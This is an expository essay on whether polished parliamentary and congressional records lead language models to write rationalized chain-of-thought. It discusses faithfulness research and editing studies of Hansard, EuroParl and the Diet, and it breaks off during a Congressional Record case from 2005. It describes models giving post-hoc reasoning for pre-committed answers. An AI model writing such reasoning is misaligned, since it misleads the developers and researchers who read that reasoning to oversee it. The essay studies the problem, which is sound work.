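# How polished public records skew the picture of reasoning that language models learn from

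## The question and its background

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people finished before publishing, which tends to leave out the thinking behind it. Suppose a member of a parliamentary committee says, "The bridge cost, I think it was forty, no, sorry, fourteen million pounds." The published record reads, "The bridge cost £14 million." This gives the correct figure but omits her wrong first guess, her correction, and the "I think" that helped listeners judge how far to trust her memory.

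Polished public records show conclusions far more often than they show people reaching them. The question is whether a language model trained on these records learns to write reasons in the same way, as a case for an answer it got by some other route. This matters because developers and safety researchers now read models' written reasoning to find out why a model did what it did. If the writing only makes a case for the answer, they learn little from it.

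An official record is the published, edited account of what people said in a parliament, committee or similar body. A word-for-word transcript keeps everything, including fillers, repeats and false starts. The committee member's "forty, no, sorry, fourteen" is a self-repair, a speaker's correction of her own words in mid-sentence. Her "I think" is a hedge, a phrase that marks how sure she is. The UK Parliament defines Hansard, its official report, as a "substantially verbatim" account with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. This definition covers self-repairs, since they contain obvious mistakes, but it does not mention hedges. Researchers have measured how much editors remove in practice by comparing records with recordings.

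### How a language model is trained

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a collection of text. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), models learn the structure of language and gain broad knowledge at this stage, from collections that now run to trillions of tokens.

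Pretraining drives down a quantity called the loss, which Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, write out as a formula. For a single document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and training averages this over all the documents. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, and p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model has read "The bridge cost £" and gives "14" a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.11. Training nudges θ, over and over, so that the total falls.

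Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape a model's behavior. Part of it is more imitation, this time of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, such as a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each token of that text becomes input for the tokens after it, so a model can use an intermediate result it has written down, but it may also never use it.

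### Faithful and rationalized reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) follow Jacovi and Goldberg in calling an explanation faithful when it aligns with the model's true reasoning process. Faithful reasoning is therefore text that reflects what led the model to its answer, while rationalized reasoning is text that justifies an answer reached in some other way. Many papers call rationalized reasoning post-hoc reasoning, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines as intermediate steps that a model constructs retroactively to support a predetermined answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call that answer "pre-committed".

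A model asked whether a fourteen-million-pound bridge was good value may settle on yes because the questioner sounds hopeful, then write three sensible sentences about traffic and tolls. Even if every sentence is true and the argument is valid, the text is a rationalization, because traffic and tolls did not influence the answer.

Sensible sentences like these are plausible, but *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, while a faithful one accurately reflects the causal process that drove the model's output. Zaman and Srivastava caution that reasoning text can leave out an influence on the answer and still be accurate about the rest, because a model spreads its computation over a very large number of parallel operations and any account in sentences has to compress them. They call such text incomplete, and they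 object to tests that count every omission as unfaithfulness. Showing that reasoning is rationalized requires showing that the stated reasons did not produce the answer, which is harder than finding an unstated reason.

### Three links

An official record misrepresenting a debate is a separate failure from a model's text misrepresenting the model's own computation. A model could train on heavily doctored records, repeat their errors about who said what, and still describe exactly how it reached its own answers. Another model could train on flawless word-for-word transcripts and, because hesitant prose is as easy to imitate as confident prose, learn to write "hmm, no, wait" when its computation hasn't changed course.

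Getting from edited records to unfaithful models takes a hypothesis with three links:

1. Records drop the traces of thinking. Editors take out self-repairs, hedges and false starts, and readers of the record cannot tell that they were there.
2. Models pick up what the records show. A model that trains on text without those traces comes to write, and perhaps to reason, without them.
3. This makes models' own reasoning text unfaithful. The model's stated reasons justify its answers and do not reflect how it got them.

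One link can hold while the next fails. Editors might cut heavily, but models might still learn hesitation from other sources. Or a model might fully adopt the confident style and still accurately report the steps it took. The links also need different evidence. For the first, it consists of records and recordings. For the second, researchers train systems on edited and unedited accounts of the same thing. In problem solving, they compare training on process traces, which record the steps taken, including dead ends, with training on clean solutions, which show only the steps that worked. The third link needs tests that compare a model's reasoning text with its computation.

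Let Z be the deliberation in the speaker's head, S what she said aloud in the committee room, and X the printed record. While deliberating, she may first have recalled the cost of the whole road scheme and then the bridge's part of it. Editing is a function E that turns speech into print, so X = E(S), and the full sequence is Z → S → X.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, use Z and X in much the same sense for writing in general, without a separate stage for speech. They treat web text (X) as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process (Z). They write the joint probability as p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z), meaning that the thinking happens first and the text follows from it. Standard pretraining fits only p(X), the distribution of the text.

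Both arrows lose information. E maps many different speeches to the same record, so nobody can work back from X to the speech. If the committee member had said "fourteen million" without a stumble, X would have been identical. The step from Z to S probably loses more, because people do not say everything they think and may not even know all of it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological work suggesting that people can lack direct access to the processes behind their own judgments, so S may already contain some rationalizing. Even a word-for-word transcript gives a model only S, because no document records Z. Some researchers fill this gap with reconstructed thoughts, which a model writes to stand for the thinking behind an existing document, but these are guesses at Z made from X.

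### What pretraining permits

A language model's loss on a document depends only on the document's tokens and the probabilities the model gave them. Two models that compute in different ways but assign the same probabilities therefore get the same loss on every document. When the document is an argument, the loss measures how well the model predicts the author's next step. It doesn't measure whether the model took similar steps to reach its prediction.

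Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this point in *Position*. They observe that the standard objectives for imitation and reinforcement learning both score each input separately. Imitation adds up log-probabilities over pairs of input and output, and reinforcement learning adds up the expected reward for the output on each input. Faithfulness, however, is a relation between several outputs, because it concerns whether the model's account of its behavior fits what it does elsewhere. They propose adding a term to the objective that compares the model's outputs on two prompts. The second prompt changes the factor that the model's chain of thought gave as deciding its first answer. The term is 0 if the stated reasoning explains the difference between the two cases, and −1 if it does not. Although pretraining does not require consistent behavior, Pres and colleagues grant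 that it may also emerge from the ordinary objectives, given a capable enough model and enough varied data.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models do not always start out with the skill of self-report and must then acquire it through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own inner states.

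So pretraining permits rationalized reasoning, but the lack of a penalty does not show that pretraining produces it. A model that imitates polished arguments may still rely on the text as it writes.

Cox and colleagues studied five small models that had been post-trained to follow instructions. They tried to predict each model's yes-or-no answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.988 or higher in all five models for a task about spotting anachronisms. For logical deduction, where the reasoning text improved accuracy most, the scores ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. Each model had the same training for both tasks, so a habit learned from polished prose cannot by itself explain the difference. How much the model needed the reasoning seems to matter a good deal. But the contrast is less clean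 than these scores suggest, because when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task, including every pairing with logical deduction.

Post-training can also create pressures that have nothing to do with edited records. Cox and colleagues describe a model trained to be helpful and honest that is given an easy question along with reasoning that contains a mistake. The model can give the right answer, which the reasoning does not support, or follow the mistake to a wrong one. Most users would want the right answer, but giving it makes the reasoning text unfaithful.

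A defender of the third link therefore needs a mechanism, and there is a reasonable but conjectural candidate. People who write up a finished argument usually know the conclusion before they write the first line. A reader who guesses that conclusion early can predict the steps in between more easily, and so can a model. Pretraining on finished arguments would then favor models that settle on a conclusion first and fill in the steps afterwards, which is close to the definition of a pre-committed answer. Pretraining on raw deliberation would favor this less, because the person thinking did not yet know the conclusion. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes a weaker connection, naming training on a broad spectrum of human language as a key factor behind plausible chains of thought. That would explain why models' rationales convince people, but it leaves open whether the rationales are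 also faithful.

### How much official-record text models train on

AI companies seldom publish a full breakdown of their training data, but two open collections come with inventories. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) contains 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from 30 sources of public-domain and openly licensed text, then trained two models, both named Comma, on a filtered and reweighted version, which repeats some sources several times and uses others only in part.

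| Training mix | Source | Size | Passes | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | EuroParl (European Parliament) | 4.59 GiB | 2 | 0.73% |
| Comma | UK Hansard | 9.6 GB | 6 | 1.44% |
| Comma | US Government Publishing Office | 36.1 GB | 0.25 | 0.23% |

EuroParl contains the European Parliament's proceedings from 1996 to 2012 in 21 languages, so much of it is translation and is further removed from what speakers said. Gao and colleagues also considered the US Congressional Record but left it out, mainly because they found a large amount of extremely racist material in it.

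Hansard accounts for 14.4 billion of roughly a trillion tokens, in large part because of the weighting. It made up about 0.5% of the filtered text before Kandpal and colleagues reweighted their sources. They assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality and repeated them six times. The final stretch of training used about 38 billion tokens from sources that they rated highly, and they included neither Hansard nor the Government Publishing Office in it.

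Even these shares overstate the amount of recorded deliberation. The Government Publishing Office material includes congressional hearings, but also budget reports, economic indicators and the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices. The Hansard material includes written answers and ministerial statements that may never have been spoken aloud. However, general web crawls may contain more copies of parliamentary pages, which the inventories would list under another heading.

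Parliamentary text makes up under 1% of the Pile and under 2% of the Comma mix, so models do not learn most of what they know about giving reasons from parliaments. If the hypothesis is right, it has to hold for finished writing in general, which is far more common. Research papers alone made up about 34% of the Comma mix. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof shows a logical flow but leaves out the trial and error behind it, and that a legal opinion concisely states the conclusion a judge reached by weighing precedents and social effects.

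Some of the text in the mix is unpolished, however. About 6% came from discussion threads on GitHub, where programmers report faults and argue over fixes, and the collection keeps those comments as first posted. Another 0.8% came from chat logs. The training data therefore includes some examples of people making mistakes in public and changing their minds, which counts somewhat against the second link.

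Official records are still the best place to measure the editing. Parliaments record their sittings, so a researcher can compare the published transcript with what was said and count what the editing removed. This is harder to do for published proofs because mathematicians throw away most of their abandoned attempts.

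## Parliamentary records compared with recordings

*Quantitative Analysis of Editing in Transcription Process in Japanese and European Parliaments* (Kawahara, 2024) compares the official records of two legislatures with word-for-word transcripts of the recordings. The European material came from English speeches at some of the European Parliament's plenary sessions in 2007, with the official text taken from EuroParl, which is also part of the Pile. The Japanese material came from committee meetings of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's Diet, between 2005 and 2007. Kawahara measured edit distance, which counts the word deletions, insertions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

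| | European Parliament | Japanese Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the word-for-word transcript | 30,900 | 418,000 |
| Words in the official record | 27,100 | 379,000 |
| Share of words edited | 20.5% | 12.9% |

The European sample is small, about three and a half hours of speech at 150 words a minute. Kawahara attributes the heavier editing there partly to the many members of the European Parliament who are not native speakers of English. Another reason is that English grammar is stricter. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, and editors don't have to restore it. The gap between the two parliaments is therefore probably due more to language than to how keen the editors were to tidy the speeches.

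Kawahara also sorted the edits by type, as shares of all the edits in each parliament.

| Type of edit | European Parliament | Japanese Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove fillers ("um") | 11.6% | 46.7% |
| Remove repeats and self-repairs | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| Remove discourse markers ("OK") | 1.8% | 18.4% |
| Remove extraneous expressions ("Thank you") | 16.8% | 3.0% |
| Correct grammatical errors | 20.1% | 7.5% |
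| Correct colloquial expressions | 18.0% | 8.4% |
| Reorder words | 19.6% | 5.9% |

Nearly half of the Japanese edits removed fillers. Well over half of the European Parliament edits corrected grammar, replaced colloquial wording or reordered words. One editor changed "Finnish incoming presidency" to "incoming Finnish presidency", which removes no evidence of how the speaker was thinking.

Some of the other European edits may hide more. Apart from fillers, the words that editors removed most often were "thank you", "I think" and "also". They often inserted "also" too, so some of those deletions may just have moved the word. "I think" is not among the frequent insertions. A member who says "I think the directive has failed" may be unsure, softening a criticism, or taking another second to find the next word. Kawahara does not report how many cases were of each kind, or how often editors left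 the phrase in.

Editors also frequently changed "would" to "should". This may be a matter of style, since "we would welcome a report" and "we should welcome a report" can mean the same thing in formal British English. But "the Commission would publish the figures" describes what the Commission would do in some situation, while "the Commission should publish the figures" is a demand. Kawahara gives the pattern without the surrounding sentences, so it is unclear how often the change affected the meaning.

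The one Japanese passage that Kawahara prints with its edits marked is more reassuring about hedges. A committee member questions the finance minister, and the editors make more than fifteen deletions, nearly all of them fillers and particles. They also delete a softening "ga" at the end of the question. But the reply, about an economic forecast, keeps its two main qualifications. The speaker still limits the forecast to what the government can currently predict, and says only that he believes the government has set it out fairly clearly.

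Editing in the Diet then fell by 40% between 2007 and 2016. If the fall was even across committees, it would have brought the 12.9% down to just under 8%. Kawahara suggests that technology was partly responsible. Since 2011, speech recognition software has given reporters a full draft to edit, whereas reporters using shorthand edited as they typed. The Diet also broadcasts and archives all its meetings online, so anyone can compare the record with what members said.

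Editors stopped reordering phrases and began to accept more colloquial expressions, some discourse markers and some repeats, such as those for emphasis. However, Kawahara still lists self-repairs among the things that editors must remove.

### A self-repair in the Finnish Parliament

Eero Voutilainen, who has edited the Finnish Parliament's record since 2010 and helped write its editing manual, prints speeches beside their published versions in *Written representation of spoken interaction in the official parliamentary transcripts* (2023). These pairs show what a reader loses in a particular sentence, which percentages do not. In February 2018, a member was explaining how many hours a person had to work before certain payments began to build up. The two versions translate roughly as follows.

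| What the member said | What the record has |
|---|---|
| And here too, as Minister Lindström | As Minister Lindström |
| finished the presentation in his speech, that (pause) eighteen hours is the limit, | finished the presentation in his speech, 18 hours is the limit, |
| and from there it then starts building up, all the | and from there everything |
| le-, re-, required unemployment- (breath) emp- | required then starts building up, |
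| into this (pause) uh, employment benefits, or | |
| (pause) unemployment benefits, | the money going into unemployment benefits |
| uh, coming, uh, these (pause) sums start to build up. | starts to build up. |

The member begins with the right word, "unemployment", but breaks off. After another false start and a pause of just over half a second, the member says "employment benefits", then corrects this to "unemployment benefits". The record contains only the last version, so it reads as though the member had the term ready all along.

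The editing is otherwise light, leaving money "building up" twice in one sentence. But the editor also cut the opening "and here too", apparently as a false start. Voutilainen points out that in some contexts these words could connect a remark to something earlier in the speech. If they did so here, the editor removed a small piece of the argument.

Voutilainen argues more generally that self-repairs and planning expressions, such as "uh" and the Finnish equivalent of "like", let people see how a speaker builds a turn. Without them, a speech may look more controlled and deliberate than it was. That fits the first link well, but this repair is weak evidence of reasoning, because the member was searching for a word and need not have changed any belief about benefits. A speaker who says "forty, no, sorry, fourteen million" may be correcting a belief about the cost, or may just have mispronounced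 the number. The Finnish practice removes the repair in both cases.

However, a slip or correction stays in the record if the speaker or someone else comments on it. In 2017 a member opened with the wrong form of address for the chair, and another member called out the right one. The first member accepted the correction and thanked the chamber. The record includes all of this because the reply would make no sense without the mistake. But when a member in 2012 said "air-conditioning change" instead of "climate change" (the Finnish words are very similar), the editor put in the right word.

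Finnish editors also leave an error alone if the speaker clearly had the wrong information, since members are responsible for their own facts. Suppose two members believe the bridge cost forty million pounds. "Forty" goes into the record for the one who never finds out, but only "fourteen" goes in for the one who remembers the right figure in mid-sentence. The record therefore contains mistakes that nobody noticed and mistakes that other people pointed out, but it rarely includes speakers noticing their own. A model that is supposed to learn to check its work gets few examples of people doing so.

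Editing practices differ between parliaments. *FT Speech* (2020), which describes a collection of Danish parliamentary recordings, reports that Danish editors correct factual errors as well as slips of the tongue. Even the uncorrected "forty" might therefore be missing from a Danish record.

### Hedges in the British record

The British rules date from 1893, when Hansard was a commercial publication that drew heavily on newspaper reports. That year, a House of Commons committee asked for a full report in the first person. The "substantially verbatim" definition comes from this committee, which also insisted that editors keep everything that adds to a speech's meaning or helps make its case. *Speech in the British Hansard* (Alexander, 2023) recounts that a second committee repeated this wording in 1907, that Parliament began producing the report itself in 1909, and that the wording remains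 in force.

In 1908 the Financial Secretary told the Commons that such a report puts members' efforts to express their thoughts into "something like literary shape". He was describing something close to the first link in the argument, though he considered it an improvement.

The definition does not mention hedges, so a reporter has to decide whether an "I think" is redundant or adds to the meaning. Alexander has informally shadowed Hansard reporters over seven years and found that they commonly cut "I think" and "I believe" when the phrase does not show how committed the speaker is to the statement. They take care to keep hedges that show what the speaker perceives or believes, and sometimes consult colleagues about difficult cases. They also remove false starts, stutters and fillers such as "I mean", along with many uses of "actually" and "really".

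These observations show that the reporters try to tell real doubt from a habit of speech, but they include no counts of how often the reporters succeed. Tone of voice helps, and reporters attend the debate as well as working from audio. Still, a reporter can't always know whether a minister who says "I think the scheme will be ready by June" doubts that it will be.

An 1840 report in the commercial Hansard may have removed a speaker's hedge, though there was no sound recording to check it against. Lord Palmerston, the Foreign Secretary, was discussing a dispute between the Ottoman sultan and the ruler of Egypt, the Pacha. The *Mirror of Parliament*, a rival publication that employed shorthand writers, quoted him as saying "my opinion is, that the Pacha is the aggressor". Hansard copied its version from a newspaper, the *Morning Chronicle*, which had "it was the Pacha who was the aggressor".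 Alexander thinks different shorthand writers produced the two reports. If the *Mirror* was right, Hansard turned Palmerston's opinion about who started the conflict into a statement of fact.

The linguist Sandra Mollin compared part of a 2006 Commons debate with its Hansard report. Edwards reports in *Curating the Record of Free Speech in Parliament* that members spoke 43,793 words and Hansard printed 35,661, about 19% fewer. In Kawahara's samples, word counts fell by about 12% in the European Parliament and 9% in the Diet. The British figure comes from one debate, and word counts don't capture replaced words, so Mollin's figure does not show that Hansard's editors changed twice as much as the Diet's.

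Much of what Hansard leaves out has little to do with doubt. According to Alexander's summary of findings by Mollin and by Stef Slembrouck, a linguist who studied Hansard in 1992, the record drops repetition, hesitation, contractions, the general "you", the "going to" future and often intensifying adverbs. Voutilainen gives some of Mollin's examples of changed verbs: "make sure" becomes "ensure", "look at" becomes "consider" and "have to" becomes "must". The first of these changes makes a speaker sound more formal but no more certain. Slembrouck, according to a University of Westminster blog post, saw the process as a kind of translation from spoken into formal written language.

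Cribb and Rochford's *The Transcription and Representation of Spoken Political Discourse in the UK House of Commons* (2018) compares the Hansard reports of Prime Minister's questions with what members said, looking at changes of wording and grammar, speakers' delivery, and interruptions from the chamber. It concludes that Hansard "does what it purports to do", but that readers need other tools alongside it. In Coventry University's *Researchers call for Parliament to modernise its record keeping* (2018), Rochford says that Hansard omits shouts of agreement or dismay, for example, which can subtly change the meaning of what a speaker said. Their criticism is mostly about how Hansard represents delivery and audience reaction. It supports the first link only in part, because shouts from other members don't show the speaker's own thinking.

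The evidence on hedges is stronger for the European Parliament. Besides Kawahara's word list, there is a 2013 study by Cucchi that, according to Voutilainen, found that the published transcripts lack some hedges, such as "I think" and "of course". "I think" can lower the speaker's stated confidence, while "of course" usually raises it. Cutting both removes information about how sure speakers were, but doesn't necessarily make them sound surer overall.

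Corrections to Hansard have also caused trouble in Britain when someone had already responded to the original words. In 1929 a member of the Commons complained that a minister had corrected figures in Hansard after the member had asked further questions about the wrong ones. The questions looked ridiculous in print. The Speaker replied that members were entitled to correct errors in their speeches and to put them into grammatical form. Members of the US Congress have gone much further in rewriting what they said. Feldman's *Unfit for Hansard?* finds few cases of outright removal at Westminster, including one that failed in 1966, when the Speaker restored words that the Chancellor of the Exchequer had struck out because they might have offended farmers.

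### Australia, and editing over time

Most of these comparisons cover a few hours or a few years. The longest covers Australian parliamentary speech from 1946 to 2015. In *Salient differences between Australian oral parliamentary discourse and its official written records*, Kotze and colleagues (2023) matched transcripts of recordings with the corresponding Hansard text. They first read the pairs closely and listed the differences, including those in pronouns, discourse markers and modals, which are verbs such as "might" and "must" that can show how likely or necessary something is. They then used a statistical method from the linguist Douglas Biber to examine groups of grammatical features that tend to occur together, such as those typical of conversation or of dense informative prose.

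The published text had fewer signs of people processing language as they spoke, and it was less informal, denser and more conservative in its grammar. All these differences shrank over the period. The first finding directly supports the first link, and the appearance of modals suggests that "would" and "should" in the European Parliament were not an isolated case. But a change in how often modals occur does not by itself show that editors made speakers sound more certain. For example, replacing "have to" with "must" adds a modal without making the obligation stronger.

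The instructions to Australian editors bear more directly on reasoning. Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* allows minimal changes to speeches in the chambers to make the meaning clear and "the argument coherent". If a member's argument was incoherent because she had not yet worked it out, an editor who follows this instruction may remove the evidence of that. The statement also forbids adding to or taking away from the meaning, so an editor should repair only the expression of an argument and leave its gaps alone. In practice, it can be hard to repair the expression without filling a gap. If a member makes two claims without connecting them, inserting "because" repairs the grammar but also supplies a reason.

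For committee witnesses, however, Australian editors should generally keep the exact words, even if they are confusing or ungrammatical. Politically sensitive subjects also call for a stricter approach. Records of the same parliament can therefore differ in how much thinking they preserve, and a training collection that labels them all "Hansard" hides the difference.

Editors in other parliaments also add material. In Iceland, transcribers are supposed to reproduce the speech as accurately as possible, though they may remove repetitions. Editors then correct grammar and often add context to make the record clearer, according to *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018). Danish editors also add context to clarify the speaker's intentions. These records may therefore include a step that the speaker had in mind but never said. In the earlier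 model, the editor is guessing at part of Z, the speaker's deliberation, and adding it to X, the record.

In late nineteenth-century Finland, stenographers were supposed to turn "lousy" speeches into exemplary ones. Some critics complained that the results sounded as if one person had given them all. Voutilainen reports that this approach to editing lasted well into the 1980s, and that editors also used to correct false figures and inappropriate behavior. Broadcasts later made it easy to compare the record with the session, and attitudes to spoken language changed. Japan, Australia and Finland all moved towards lighter editing, so when a model trains on several decades of their records, the older ones contain more polished deliberation than modern practice would suggest.

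### How much of the editing removes evidence of thinking

Kawahara's categories allow a rough estimate of how much is noise and how much is evidence of thinking, though they do not separate the two. Correcting grammar, changing word order and replacing "but" with "however" are mostly noise for this purpose. Self-repairs are evidence of thinking because they show a speaker rejecting one version and choosing another, but they share a category with plain repeats such as "the the bridge", which show very little. Hedges such as "I think" have no category of their own and probably fall under extraneous expressions, together with "Thank you".

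The table below starts with repeats and self-repairs alone and adds one category at a time. Multiplying each share of edits by the overall editing rate gives the number of edited words per hundred. This assumes that Kawahara's shares count edited words and not separate edits, which Kawahara does not specify.

| Categories counted as possible evidence | European Parliament: share of edits | European Parliament: words per 100 | Diet: share of edits | Diet: words per 100 |
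|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats and self-repairs | 11.0% | 2.3 | 9.4% | 1.2 |
| + extraneous expressions | 27.8% | 5.7 | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| + discourse markers | 29.6% | 6.1 | 30.8% | 4.0 |
| + fillers | 41.2% | 8.4 | 77.5% | 10.0 |

The second row gives the most reasonable upper limit for self-repairs and hedges combined, at 28% of the edits in the European Parliament and 12% in the Diet. The true figures are lower because both categories also contain repeats and pleasantries. Some hedges may have been counted under other headings, and a change from "would" to "should" would count as a correction, but such cases would have to be very common to change the overall result. So most of the editing in both parliaments removed or changed something other than a correction or an expression of doubt.

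An "um" shows that the speaker needed time but not which alternatives the speaker considered, so a model that learned to write "um" would learn very little about reasoning from it. Fillers could still be counted as evidence, since Voutilainen treats hesitation sounds as traces of planning. If they are counted, the Diet loses more evidence than the European Parliament, which reverses the order in the second row.

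Although 2.3 words per hundred is a small share, it means that European editors removed about one repeat or self-repair every 35 seconds of speech, if a typical one takes up two words. In a ten-minute speech, listeners may hear the speaker stumble or change course about seventeen times, but almost none of this appears in the written record. The first link is therefore well supported for self-repairs. Editors routinely remove them in all the parliaments with detailed evidence, even in Finland and Britain, where the editing is otherwise restrained.

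Readers also cannot tell where the cuts are. Hansard has always made clear that its reports are not verbatim, as Alexander points out, but it does not mark where editors removed a correction. Finnish editors do use an ellipsis when a speaker abandons a longer, meaningful phrase, so some unfinished thoughts remain visible.

The evidence that official records remove hedges is weaker. Editors in the European Parliament and at Westminster cut many of them, but no study cited here reports what share remains. In Voutilainen's Finnish examples, the record keeps one speaker's "probably" and another's "in my view". Records preserve speakers' reasons much better than their hedges. Alexander judges that the British record since 1909 reflects the content of speeches very accurately, and if a member argues for a bridge because of traffic, Hansard will include that reason.

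Some speeches also contained few traces of deliberation to begin with. Members often read from a text that they or their staff prepared, and most of the hesitation happened during the writing. Comparing a record with a recording measures only what was lost between speech and print, so it misses whatever disappeared earlier. The total loss is therefore larger than the editing figures suggest, but parliamentary editors aren't responsible for most of it.

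### The editors' defense

Editors have a good argument for this tidying, since a literal transcript can misrepresent a speaker. John Campbell, who reported on Parliament in the early nineteenth century and later became Lord Chancellor, observed that listeners hardly notice a speaker's inaccuracies and repetitions because the speaker's voice, eyes and gestures make up for them. In print, he thought, the same flaws would "offend and perplex us".

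The Finnish records office wants readers to be as close as possible to the position of someone listening in the chamber, so the text should be no harder or easier to follow than the speech. Self-repairs are common in speech and listeners overlook them, but in print they attract attention. A transcript that keeps them all may therefore give readers the false impression that a competent member is unsure of the subject.

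In one Finnish example, an editor changed a member's words to keep the meaning. In 2021 the member argued that lifting restrictions was "in my view also justified", paused, and added "considering vaccination coverage". The pause and the emphasis showed that "also" belonged with vaccination coverage, which was one more reason to lift the restrictions. In a word-for-word transcript without marks for pauses, readers would attach "also" to "justified" and misunderstand the member's reasoning. The editor moved "also" so that the printed sentence gives the reason the member meant.

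This is a strong defense of the record as an account of what members meant, but it is less convincing for self-repairs if the purpose is to learn how people reach conclusions. Removing "forty, no, sorry" helps a reader who wants to know the cost of the bridge, but someone studying how people catch their own errors needs those words, however skillful the editing.

Editing may even make hedges a better guide to a speaker's doubt. People often say "I think" out of habit, so the phrase is a poor sign of uncertainty in raw speech. If reporters cut the habitual uses and keep those that express real uncertainty, "I think" becomes more informative in Hansard than it was in the chamber, and a model could learn from the record when the phrase is worth using. That depends on the reporters' judgment, which none of these studies tested. Researchers could test it by collecting a few hundred deleted hedges,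 playing the recordings to the speakers soon after they spoke, and asking how sure they had been.

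## The Congressional Record and a debate that was never spoken

The parliamentary editors in the previous section worked from speeches that people had given. The Congressional Record, the daily account of debates in the US Congress, also includes speeches that were never delivered. Its account of one day in 2005 includes a long conversation between senators that never happened. The first link is that records lose traces of thinking, but this record also gained false traces.

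### How a speech reaches the Record

The law requires the Record to be "substantially a verbatim report" of proceedings. Mantel (1959), in *The Congressional Record*, describes how reporters and members produced it in the 1950s. Official reporters worked in relays, each taking down a few minutes of debate and transcribing it at once. This gave members time to revise their words before the printing deadline, and senators routinely did. Senator Richard Neuberger had seen colleagues "virtually rewriting the speeches and retorts" they had just delivered. Some cut remarks they had made in anger, and others improved weak replies. A reply that seems quick in the printed debate might therefore be one the senator thought of later.

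Members of the House of Representatives ask for leave to "revise and extend" their remarks, which lets them change what they said and add material they did not say, even a whole speech. The House usually agrees by unanimous consent, meaning nobody objects. According to the *Congressional Record* chapter (2024) of House Practice, the House's guide to its own procedure, members were already printing undelivered speeches in 1852. The custom spread because the House had grown too large for everyone to explain their reasons on the floor.

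Many of these additions go into a section at the back called Extensions of Remarks, which replaced an older appendix in 1968. But the manager of a bill typically obtains five days for all members to add remarks about it, and the permanent edition puts those remarks right after the general debate. Readers can't tell from their position that they were added days later.

Revision could also damage other people's words. Representative Thomas Curtis complained in the 1950s that some members had changed their side of an exchange so much that the opponent's unrevised reply no longer made sense. The British member whose questions looked ridiculous in the 1929 Hansard had the same grievance.

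### The marks for unspoken text

In 1978 Congress began to mark unspoken text with a bullet symbol. According to the U.S. House rule book for the Congress that began in 1995, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, bullets go before and after a statement if "no part" of it was spoken. So if a member said "I rise in support of the bridge" and handed in ten more pages, those pages needed no bullets.

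The House closed this gap in 1986 by requiring a different typeface for inserted material, so readers can now see where the speaking stopped. Members could still make technical, grammatical and typographical corrections without marking them, much like the light editing Hansard's reporters do. The new typeface did not reveal deletions, and within a few years the House had ordered an inquiry into unauthorized ones. In 1995 it wrote the "substantially verbatim" requirement into its standing rules, barred members from deleting words they had spoken, and made the rule a standard of conduct. If a member now revises the substance of a speech, the House prints the speech as delivered, followed by the revised version in the other typeface.

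These rules still let House members publish speeches they never gave, as long as the speeches are printed in a different typeface. Members can also remove unparliamentary language with the House's permission. But they may not insert an entire colloquy (an exchange between members) that did not take place.

The Senate kept the bullet for undelivered remarks, with a large exception. Amer (2008) explains in *A User's Guide to the Congressional Record*, written for Congress's research service, that with unanimous consent the Senate prints such remarks as if a senator had spoken them. The journalist Emily Bazelon reported in Slate in March 2006 that a senator signs the statement and writes "live" on it, and the Senate routinely consents. A bullet is therefore good evidence that nobody spoke the words, but readers can't assume that remarks without one were delivered.

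### The exchange of 21 December 2005

In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled in *Rasul v. Bush* that prisoners at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay could petition for habeas corpus, which means asking a court to decide whether their detention is lawful. Almost all of them then did. Salim Hamdan, allegedly a former driver for Osama bin Laden, had already filed a petition challenging his trial by a military commission. On 7 November 2005 the Court agreed to hear his case.

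Three days later Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed taking such cases away from the courts, including those already under way. *Senators Kyl and Graham's Hamdan v. Rumsfeld Scam* (Dean, 2006), a column hostile to both senators, describes what followed. The Senate passed Graham's amendment by 49 votes to 42. It then voted 84 to 14 for a revised version that Graham had negotiated with Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Jon Kyl, a Republican. This version no longer stated that the ban on habeas petitions covered pending cases, which Levin took to mean that Hamdan's case could continue. The provisions became part of the Detainee Treatment Act, which was included in a large defense bill, and the final text came before the Senate on 21 December.

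The Senate approved the bill within minutes and without a roll call. According to SCOTUSblog's *Hamdan and a few minutes in the Senate*, a recording by C-SPAN, the network that broadcasts Congress, contains little beyond congratulations and no debate about what the law meant. Yet the Congressional Record (2005) covers the bill in about twenty pages. Eight of those pages contain a conversation between Kyl and Graham, which Dean puts at about 12,000 words. It would take 80 minutes to speak at 150 words a minute.

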